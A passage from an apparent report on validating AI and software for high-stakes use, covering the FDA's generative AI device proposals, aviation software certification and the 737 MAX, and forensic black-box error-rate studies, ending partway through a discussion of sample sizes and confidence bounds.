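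Lawyers and companies mostly accept the two axes but say the FDA has not explained how to use them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not specify what evidence each position on the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that two manufacturers could rate similar products differently, and that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around a category instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples.

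The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. The Chamber is right that a tool for preparing questions before an appointment may be harmless. But the FDA is cautious because patients are less able to notice a wrong answer, which is usually true. A manufacturer that thinks its product is an exception could test whether patients catch the product's mistakes.

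### Competency assessment

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask. The FDA is considering a two-stage evaluation for generative AI, similar to how medical schools assess students. Schools cannot test a student on every possible patient, so they examine a sample of the student's knowledge and then watch the student work under supervision.

The first stage is *benchmarking*, which means running large numbers of test cases through the device without involving patients. The manufacturer would test the finished product, with its instructions and safeguards in place, and not just the foundation model inside it. The paper proposes ten elements, from which the manufacturer would choose according to the use and risk:

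- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task, and admitting uncertainty.
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as drug doses, and clear communication.
- **Generalisability:** consistent answers when someone repeats or rephrases a question, and performance across groups of patients, including different dialects and levels of literacy.
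- **Agentic conduct**, for software that carries out several steps by itself: planning safely, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

The manufacturer should fix its methods and acceptance criteria before testing. Whoever grades the answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, and the FDA would apply this to an AI grader too. The FDA also warns that a foundation model may have been trained on the answers to public test sets, in which case a high score reflects memorization more than skill.

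The second stage, *clinical confirmation*, has five approaches, ordered from least to most rigorous. Suppose a company sells an app that asks people about chest pain and tells them whether to go to hospital.

1. *Retrospective evaluation* runs the device on real records. The company could use old calls to a nurse helpline, but those contain only the answers to the nurse's questions, so they would not show whether the app asks the right ones.
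2. *Shadow deployment* runs the device alongside normal care and hides its output from everyone involved. The app could listen to today's calls, with the same limitation.
3. *Standardised patients* are actors who follow a script. The app would now ask its own questions, though an actor may describe the pain more clearly than a frightened patient would.
4. *Clinician adjudication* has doctors judge how the device handled real cases.
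5. A *prospective study*, which may be randomised, measures what happens when patients use the device.

The FDA might not require a prospective study for every device, but a company would have good reason to run one for this app. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the scenarios directly, language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. Those models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but benchmarking alone would have missed the problem because it arose in the conversations between people and the models.

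The FDA suggests judging answers that have no single correct form against either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The second standard is easier to meet but risky by itself, because a device could match the median doctor's average score while missing heart attacks that almost any doctor would recognise. The manufacturer should therefore set a separate, stricter limit for dangerous mistakes.

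The Chamber wants tests of specific tasks in a defined use and rejects "competency" as the goal, because passing a general assessment may suggest that the software has human-like ability. This is a strong objection, since exams work for doctors partly because human skills tend to go together, so a student who passes probably has many skills the exam did not cover. Nobody has shown that the same holds for a language model. The ten elements are still useful as a list of things to test, provided the company claims only what its tests covered.

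Lenz (2026), a regulatory expert at a law firm, observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz finds a more serious gap in the FDA's paper, which does not discuss how to specify what a device must do when its software's output varies. Acceptance criteria should follow from that specification. For the chest pain app, the company could begin with requirements such as "sends anyone who reports crushing pain and sweating to emergency care, however they phrase it". It could then write hundreds of phrasings, test the app on them, and count the failures.

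### Master files for foundation models

A company that builds a medical device on someone else's foundation model may know little about how the developer trained it. Drug companies raised the same problem about outside vendors in their comments on the FDA's drug guidance. The model can still affect the device's safety. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) mentions that the model influences which requests the device refuses, how it formats answers and which version is running.

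The FDA has proposed a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send the FDA confidential information about the model. A device manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own submission, with the developer's permission. FDA reviewers could read the file without showing it to the manufacturer. The FDA already accepts master files for other components.

According to Innolitics, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, results for subgroups, safeguards and a commitment to announce updates. The file would not count as approval of the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device works.

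The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A developer that earns little from medical devices may decide that the paperwork is not worth doing. Innolitics hopes that developers will compete for medical customers by offering files, which is plausible if manufacturers start refusing models without one. Even then, the file would remain confidential, so hospitals could not read it. A manufacturer should ask the developer to include the update commitment in their contract, so that the manufacturer can enforce it.

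### Authority and responsibility

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. States license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that could perform a doctor's duties. The FDA deliberately left this question open. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit within existing processes, but those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers.

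Companies and doctors already disagreed before the paper appeared. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' association, considers the FDA's existing tools sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wants the agency to update its pathways.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want manufacturers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups are clearly right about testing before sale, since a doctor has neither the time nor the access to benchmark a language model. Their argument is less convincing for uses the manufacturer never claimed. If a hospital lets nurses use the chest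 pain app to triage children, it has made a new claim, which only the hospital can be expected to support.

### Clinical AI that the FDA does not review

Covington's first complaint is that the discussion paper does not say which generative AI functions count as devices. Much clinical AI does not count as a device. The FDA does not usually regulate scheduling or billing software, and it may not regulate programs that draft a doctor's notes either.

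The most important exclusion covers *clinical decision support*, software that helps a health professional decide what to do. In 2016 Congress removed some of this software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must support a professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation without relying mainly on the software. Software for patients does not qualify.

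The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. It had expected such software to offer a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements when the software gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper leaves this policy unchanged, although the paper and the policy do not match exactly.

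A program that looks for pneumonia on an X-ray needs FDA review, while a language model that reads a patient's notes and recommends an antibiotic to the doctor may not. The second could do just as much harm. The law relies on the doctor to catch the model's mistakes, and a doctor can check the test results and guidelines that the model cites. But the doctor will find it much harder to notice what the model left out, such as an allergy recorded in a note from six years ago.

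Some products for patients also avoid review. Since 2024, people who buy Dexcom's glucose sensors without a prescription have received personal wellness advice from generative AI. Dexcom said it did not need to submit this feature to the FDA first, according to MedTech Dive. A general-purpose chatbot can also avoid review, because a product's regulatory status depends on what its maker intends it for. A doctor who asks one for a diagnosis may be using it for a purpose its developer never claimed, much as the Cleveland detective did with Clearview.

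A hospital should ask every vendor whether its software has FDA clearance, and for exactly which use. If the vendor says the software is exempt, the hospital will have no predicate, special controls or public summary to examine, and will have to request the test results itself.

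## What an applicant must show an aviation authority

Aviation authorities limit how often the systems on an aircraft may fail, and the limits get stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse. The applicant must show that its design stays within these limits. The FDA sets no general limit on how often a medical device may give a wrong answer.

### Failure classes and assurance levels

The applicant first lists the ways each system could fail and works out what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts these effects into five classes. For large airliners, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

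The class also determines how much evidence the applicant needs for software that could cause the failure. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five assurance levels, each with a number of objectives that the applicant must meet. The totals below match those in *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
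|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
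| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The limit of one in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one severe accident from system faults in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight hours.

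The number 100 was a convenient guess, but the resulting limit is strict. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 450 million hours, and a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would be expected 0.45 times. The FAA keeps the one-in-a-billion limit because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

Besides calculating a low probability of catastrophe, an applicant must show that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure could cause one, however unlikely the applicant believes that failure to be. An aircraft that would crash if one sensor broke therefore doesn't meet the requirement, even if the sensor is very reliable.

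### What DO-178C demands

The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to get software approved. According to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, the standard consists of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that the applicant has met them. Applicants can propose other activities, subject to the authority's agreement.

At Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the applicant must show that the software's requirements agree with those of the larger system, and that the finished program meets the software requirements and handles abnormal inputs. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study by NASA researchers for the FAA, also lists records that let engineers identify and rebuild every released version. Level D does not require anyone to check the source code line by line.

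At Level A, the developers break each requirement into ones detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. They then trace every requirement to lines of code and tests, and every line back to a requirement. Suppose the crew must hear a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. An engineer should be able to point to the lines that compare the height with 500, the lines that check the wheels, and the tests of both. The testing is incomplete if any requirement has no test. The developers must also justify or remove any line of code that has no requirement, because it might do something nobody asked for.

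The tests must also exercise the code more thoroughly as the level rises. Level C requires them to run every statement, which a single test that triggers the warning could do for this rule. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays silent. Level A requires evidence that each condition affects the result by itself, which takes three tests:

- low with wheels up, which should trigger the warning
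- high with wheels up, which should not
- low with wheels down, which should not.

For many objectives at Level A, the person who checks an item must not be the person who wrote it.

All this shows that a program does what its requirements specify. A separate analysis of failures addresses whether those requirements are safe, and Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C depends completely on that analysis. They also found that the standard often doesn't explain why its objectives are sufficient.

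### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Engineers used to look for design errors by testing a system exhaustively. They can still do this for simple equipment, but complex software has too many possible states. Running the software for a long time and counting its failures may not be an adequate substitute.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure very low failure rates by testing. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. The average wait for a first failure would be about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. At the FAA's less demanding limit of one in a billion per hour, the average wait with one copy would still be about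 114,000 years. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough. The two NASA researchers extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers had removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, a given pair should fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, they found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose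 two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than calculated. A tester could run them for 100 years and still have about a 92% chance of never seeing a joint failure.

Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only relatively modest claims about software's reliability. Aviation authorities therefore examine how the developers worked as well as what they built. Careful requirements, independent checks and thorough tests should leave fewer mistakes in the program. This belief is reasonable and decades of safe flying support it, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from 71 completed objectives.

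### Why learned systems do not fit

Engineers can learn little about what a neural network, the kind of learned model behind most modern AI, will do by reading its source code. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) identifies this as a gap in certification, because engineers cannot easily map lines of code to requirements. They can write the requirement "recognise the signs beside a runway", but they use a learned system largely because they cannot break that requirement down into detailed rules for every sign in every kind of light.

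Code coverage is also much less meaningful for a neural network. A network runs the same few loops of multiplication and addition for every picture, so one photograph of one sign may run nearly every line. The test would score close to 100% but provide almost no evidence of how the network would handle the next photograph. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study of a network that reads airport signs, left out measures of this kind because they are not representative.

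These difficulties matter less at the bottom of the scale. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a learned system can meet every Level D objective, because Level D requires testing only against the high-level requirements. At Level C, where detailed requirements and code coverage also become mandatory, the sign reader's developers had to use a different design, with two dissimilar networks so that a mistake by one would not be enough to mislead the crew.

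Aviation standards let applicants provide less evidence for each part when it has an independent backup. But Knight and Leveson's result is a reason for caution, because two networks trained on similar pictures may misread the same faded sign. The applicant should count how often both networks are wrong on the same picture rather than multiply their separate error rates.

### Learning assurance

In a series of concept papers, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed *learning assurance* to replace the missing steps. Under this approach, training data get roughly the same care as detailed requirements do under DO-178C, because the data largely determine what the system will do.

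EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by displaying the name on a runway sign. Level 2 systems work with a person as a team and may carry out some actions under that person's oversight. Level 3 covers advanced automation that acts with little or no supervision. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A system that only displays information is at Level 1, but the applicant still needs strong evidence for it if believing a wrong answer could lead a pilot to crash.

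The applicant then defines the *operating conditions*, which EASA calls the operational design domain. These are the inputs, users and surroundings for which the applicant will test the system, and the applicant makes no claims about the system outside them. For the sign reader, they might include the camera model, the distance to the sign, the light, the weather and the countries whose signs it can read. To enforce these limits, the aircraft also needs a way to detect when it has left them and to stop displaying answers.

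The data must represent all of the operating conditions. EASA, like the FDA, also expects accurate labels, a recorded origin and separate test data. Suppose the sign reader has to work in three kinds of light, four kinds of weather and five ranges of distance, which makes 60 combinations. If 11,000 of 12,000 test pictures show clear daylight, they cover only five combinations, and the other 55 have about 18 pictures each. The overall score would then be very weak evidence of how well the sign reader works in rain at dusk.

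After training, the applicant has to show that the model performs well on data it has not seen and that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Engineers then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because rounding or compression may alter its behaviour. A diagram of these steps forms a W, with design and validation in the first V and implementation and verification on the real hardware in the second. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a processor for neural networks, describes the same W in the draft industry standard.

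Learning assurance gives an authority much more to examine than a single accuracy score, but it does not fully replace tracing. Nobody can check that a list of operating conditions includes everything that matters in the way an engineer can check that every line of conventional code has a purpose. If the developers never thought of a low sun directly behind the sign, their table of combinations will not reveal the omission. The limit that Butler and Finelli calculated also still applies. A million correctly read pictures would not come close to supporting a claim of one failure in a billion. For now, a learned system is easier to justify where its failure would be classed as minor or major, or where a conventional system limits what it can do.

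### The rules in 2026

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics (Aviacionaldia, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was still moving towards those specific requirements in September.

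The industry standard has two names, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, because two standards bodies are writing it together. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* had first analysed why existing standards could not be reliably used for AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft of the new standard for comment in August 2025. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), but EUROCAE's list of the committee's work gives a later target of 31 December 2026. The standard should eventually become an accepted way to comply with EASA's rules, much as DO-178C is for conventional software.

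The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is less detailed. It recommends starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. It also separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. The distinction matters because an authority can examine a fixed model once, whereas the evidence for a changing model may no longer apply after approval. The roadmap also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, since people remain responsible for what it does.

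None of these three documents is a finished set of requirements yet, so no applicant can have won approval under them. A company that wants to certify a learned system has to agree on conditions with the authority for its own project. The sign reader is a research case study. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a more practical candidate, a model that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. In August, the paper still cited the 2025 consultation draft of ED-324.

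### The Boeing 737 MAX

Rating a failure as less serious than it is can undermine everything that follows from the rating. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

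On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane until the plane crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157. MCAS was conventional software that did what Boeing's requirements specified, so more thorough testing against those requirements would only have confirmed that it met them.

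Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. The rule that no single failure may cause a disaster applies to failures rated catastrophic, so this lower rating let Boeing keep a design that depended on one sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA this. Its tests also left out the other alarms that a broken sensor would set off, and those alarms distracted the crews in both accidents.

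Boeing also changed MCAS during development, increasing the maximum tail movement in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that were not in close contact, so few people there could see what the change meant.

Boeing's own staff did much of the checking. The FAA delegates certification work to qualified employees of the manufacturer, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays their salaries. It does this because it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and because the company's specialists know the design better than any outsider. But those specialists may have to tell their employer that a severity rating is wrong and that correcting it will cost money and take months. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of the delegated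 employees who replied perceived potential undue pressure, according to the House committee. An authority can safely delegate many routine checks, but it should review the severity ratings itself, because they determine how much checking everything else gets.

Congress tightened the rules in 2020, and the FAA revised its guidance on failures in 2024, partly to make applicants document how quickly pilots need to respond. An applicant that relies on the crew to prevent an accident should now verify that the crew will notice the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. If the crew might not, the applicant has to consider the consequences and change the task or the system. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how likely a crew is to make a mistake, so an applicant cannot simply multiply a failure rate by an assumed rate of human error.

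### What an ordinary deployer can copy

Rating the consequences before testing takes very little effort. A hospital or police force can ask someone who does not report to the project's manager to rate how bad each mistake would be, and to do so again whenever the system gets a new power. An AI tool that starts by suggesting appointments and is later allowed to cancel them needs a new rating, just as MCAS did.

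A deployer can trace its statement of use to test cases without access to source code. The invented statement for sorting side-effect reports about Drug C included the sentence "Reports in other languages go straight to an officer." To support it, the company should be able to produce a set of Spanish and French reports and a record of where the system sent them. A sentence without such a test shows only what the company intends the system to do. The company can test its operating conditions the same way, by submitting a report about a different drug to see whether the system refuses it.

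The rule against single failures is also worth adopting for the worst outcomes. The Kentucky ruling against arrests based only on an AI match is similar. A second face-matching program would be poor corroboration because, as with the two sign-reading networks, the same blurred picture might cause errors in both.

Ordinary deployers should be more careful about copying aviation's reliance on process. Aviation authorities examine the process because they cannot measure such rare failures, but most deployers need to show error rates closer to one in 100 or one in 1,000, which they can measure. At a tenth of a second per case, a program could run 10,000 test cases in about 17 minutes. Finding out the right answers would take much longer, about 833 hours if an expert needs five minutes for each case. That is a lot for a small clinic but feasible for a group of hospitals. A certificate that the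 developer followed good procedures cannot replace this test, though it may help to explain the results.

Few deployers could afford the full Level A process. An aircraft manufacturer can spread the cost over thousands of aircraft that will fly for decades, while a software developer may replace its model within months. Airliner crashes are also public, and independent investigators recover the recorders and publish what they find. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash, less than five months after the first. By contrast, the Post Office prosecuted people on Horizon's figures for more than a decade before a court established that the software was unreliable. A wrong face match or a missed tumour can also go unnoticed for years, so a deployer that relies on a good record in service has to show that somebody was looking for mistakes.

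## Measuring the error rate and deciding how many test cases are enough

A witness who had once led the FBI's fingerprint unit put the agency's error rate at one in 11 million cases. The agency had made 11 million identifications in 11 years, and he knew of one mistake. He assumed that every mistake had been discovered. Validation does not depend on that assumption, because the tester already knows the correct answers.

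The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) criticised this testimony in a 2016 report on forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints or the marks a gun leaves on a bullet. PCAST distinguishes two kinds of validity. A method has *foundational validity* if studies have shown how often it is right under the conditions of its intended use. It has *validity as applied* if the examiner applied it reliably to the particular piece of evidence. The two correspond to parts (c) and (d) of Rule 702. For an AI system, validity as applied would depend on whether the deployer used the tested version and settings, and whether the input was as clear as the inputs in the test.

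PCAST expects a validation study to use cases like those in real work, and enough of them. Nobody who deals with the examiners should know the answers. The researchers should choose their method of analysis in advance and have no stake in the result. Other scientists should be able to see the data, and more than one group should reach similar results.

### Black-box studies of fingerprints and firearms

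Fingerprint examiners have no fixed rule for deciding that two prints match, so a tester can only give them pairs of prints and count their mistakes. FBI scientists and their collaborators published such a black-box study in 2011. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs each, drawn from a pool of 744 pairs. To make the non-matching pairs realistically hard, they searched a database of 58 million fingerprints and chose from the most similar prints that came from a different finger. The examiners declared a false match six times in 3,628 conclusive answers on non-matching pairs, a rate of 0.17%.

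A test can produce unusually few errors by chance, so PCAST would also give jurors the *upper confidence bound*, the highest true error rate that is still plausible given the number of errors and the size of the test. If the true rate were at the usual 95% bound, a test of that size would produce that few errors or fewer only 5% of the time. The table shows PCAST's figures for non-matching pairs, counting only conclusive answers.

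| Study | False matches | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI (2011) | 6 in 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police (2014) | 42 in 995 | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Firearms, four closed-set studies | 2 in 10,207 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory (2014) | 22 in 1,443 | 1.5% | 2.2% |

PCAST thinks a method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5% before a court relies on it for important judgments. The observed rate in the Miami-Dade study is below that limit, but its upper bound is above it. PCAST still accepted fingerprint analysis as foundationally valid, provided that jurors hear that the error rate could be as high as 1 in 18 according to the Miami-Dade study and 1 in 306 according to the other study.

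The error rates in the two kinds of firearms study differ by a factor of almost 80 because of the studies' design. In a *closed-set* study, examiners receive some bullets or cartridge cases and samples from every gun that could have fired them. The right gun is always there, so an examiner who picks the closest match each time can get a perfect score. Each answer also narrows the remaining choices, which the director of a US military forensic laboratory compared to solving a Sudoku. The Ames Laboratory instead gave 218 examiners 15 separate comparisons each, ten of which involved the wrong gun. A police force would repeat the closed-set mistake if it tested a face-matching program only on people whose photographs were in the database.

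PCAST concluded in 2016 that firearms analysis fell short of foundational validity, because the Ames study was the only one with a suitable design. Researchers have since run several more, but *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) concludes that every study it reviewed is invalid and that the error rates are still unknown. Maria Cuellar, a statistician who co-wrote the paper, told Undark that "we don't know how bad this is", but she doesn't claim that examiners are usually wrong.

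Fingerprint results have held up better. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners compared prints with candidates from the FBI's current, larger database. They declared false matches in 0.2% of their answers on non-matching pairs and wrongly ruled out 4.2% of the matching pairs. One examiner made most of the false matches. No two examiners made the same false match, but 15% of the wrong exclusions recurred with a different examiner, so a second examiner would probably catch false matches more often than wrong exclusions.

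An overall error rate also depends on the mix of cases in the test. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, by Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, reports 3,156 comparisons by 49 examiners, some with damaged bullets. Results varied so much with the gun, the ammunition and the examiner that the researchers advise against quoting any overall rate. Similarly, suppose an AI face-matching program is wrong on 1% of clear pictures and 10% of blurred ones. A test in which 90% of the pictures are clear gives an error rate of 1.9%, but if half of a police force's pictures are blurred, its error rate will be 5.5%.

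### Inconclusive answers and AI that declines to answer

In the Ames study, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 735 of the 2,178 comparisons with the wrong gun. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) shows how much the error rate depends on how researchers count such answers. In the FBI's 2011 fingerprint data, the false positive rate is 0.1% if inconclusive answers count as correct, 0.2% if they are excluded, and 21% if they count as mistakes.

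PCAST would leave out inconclusive answers, because evidence against a defendant normally comes from a conclusive one. PCAST's example is a method that gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. It would be absurd to call this a 1% error rate when every conclusive answer was wrong. But leaving out inconclusive answers can also mislead. In a study of bullets, some examiners never ruled out a gun on the basis of its individual marks, perhaps because their laboratories forbid it. Their only conclusive answers on non-matching bullets were false matches, so their error rate was 100% by PCAST's method and 0.4% if inconclusive answers count as correct.

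Luby and Kadane suggest checking which examiners give inconclusive answers, and on which pairs. Suppose eight examiners each judge four pairs, and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two examiners gave all of the inconclusive answers, those two are the cause. If all eight found the same pair inconclusive, that pair was probably too poor to judge. Real results fall in between, and the method estimates how much of the variation comes from the examiners and how much from the pairs.

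It is usually more informative to report accuracy both for conclusive answers and for all cases, because the two rates are useful to different people. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 228 firearms examiners. When the examiners gave a conclusive answer about cartridge cases from different guns, they were right more than 99% of the time. A juror who hears such an answer wants to know that rate. But when inconclusive answers are counted too, the examiners correctly ruled out the wrong gun in only 63.5% of these comparisons. That figure matters more to an innocent gun owner who hopes the test will clear him.

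AI systems can also decline to answer, and the usual accuracy score counts declining the same as being wrong. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. One answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The other answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The first model ranks slightly higher on accuracy, though it made almost three times as many mistakes. The second model was still wrong in more than half of the answers it gave.

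A deployer should report the number of right, wrong and declined cases, and say what happens to the declined ones. The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) likewise asks anyone who quotes a rate to say whether it covers all cases, all usable cases or only conclusive answers. The institution also needs to limit how often the system may decline, because otherwise a developer can reach almost any error rate by having the system answer only the easiest cases.

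When a system gives a score, a tester can hold the rate of one kind of error fixed and measure the rate of the other. The US standards agency NIST does this for automated fingerprint searches. According to Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy*, the best program on one FBI dataset missed 2.1% of prints when its threshold allowed false positives in 1% of searches. This makes programs easy to compare, because none can lower its miss rate by allowing more false matches.

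### DNA software and its tested range

The output of software that analyses DNA mixtures is harder to mark right or wrong. TrueAllele, the program in *State v. Pickett*, and its competitor STRmix report a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if an unrelated person did instead. To test the program, a laboratory mixes DNA from known people and calculates ratios for them and for others who contributed nothing. If the ratios are sound, at most 1 in 1,000 non-contributors should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. If a tester checks 1,000 non-contributors and 20 get ratios that high, the test has shown that the program's ratios are too high.

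The programs replaced a poor method. When Texas laboratories recalculated some older results in 2015, in one case the estimated chance that a random person would fit the mixture rose from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36. PCAST called the software a major improvement but found good evidence of its reliability for only a limited range of mixtures. The two main programs appeared reliable for mixtures of up to three people if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA and there was enough DNA in total. The published tests on four-person mixtures used between 2 and 17 different mixtures each, and the developers had done most of the testing themselves.

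Courts soon had to decide cases outside that range. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, prosecutors in Michigan used STRmix to link a man to a gun through a three-person mixture in which his supposed share was 7%. The trial judge excluded the result in 2019, and an appeals court reversed the decision in 2021. A 2018 paper had already pooled 31 laboratories' tests of STRmix, covering 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. This was a strong reply to PCAST's complaint about small numbers, though the software's developers led the study. The useful figure for a case like Gissantaner's is the error rate on mixtures with a contributor near 7%, which the total of 2,825 does not provide.

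In a New York murder case, the DNA analysis programs STRmix and TrueAllele reached different conclusions about whether a small sample from under a victim's fingernail included the defendant's DNA, and the judge excluded the evidence. Running a second program is an easy way to discover that a case may be too difficult for either. Agreement between the programs would prove less than disagreement does, for the same reason as with the two sign-reading networks.

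The deployer's operating conditions for any AI system should include the range over which the system was tested. If a case falls outside those conditions, the deployer can withhold the output or extend the test. For DNA, extending the test need not take long, as PCAST estimated that a laboratory could prepare and process hundreds of mixtures within a few weeks.

### Calculating the number of cases

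Before the test, the institution should set an *acceptance bar*, the highest error rate at which it will rely on the output. The system passes if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is below the bar.

The calculation is simplest when the test finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of getting *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

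(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is **about 3/*n***.

With no errors in 100 cases, the true rate could therefore be as high as 3%. With no errors in 10 cases, it could be as high as 26%, though the shortcut, which is less accurate for such small tests, gives 30%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the deployer needs 299 cases without an error, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05 and 0.99^298 is just over it.

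If the test finds *x* errors, the exact binomial bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing *x* errors or fewer is 5%:
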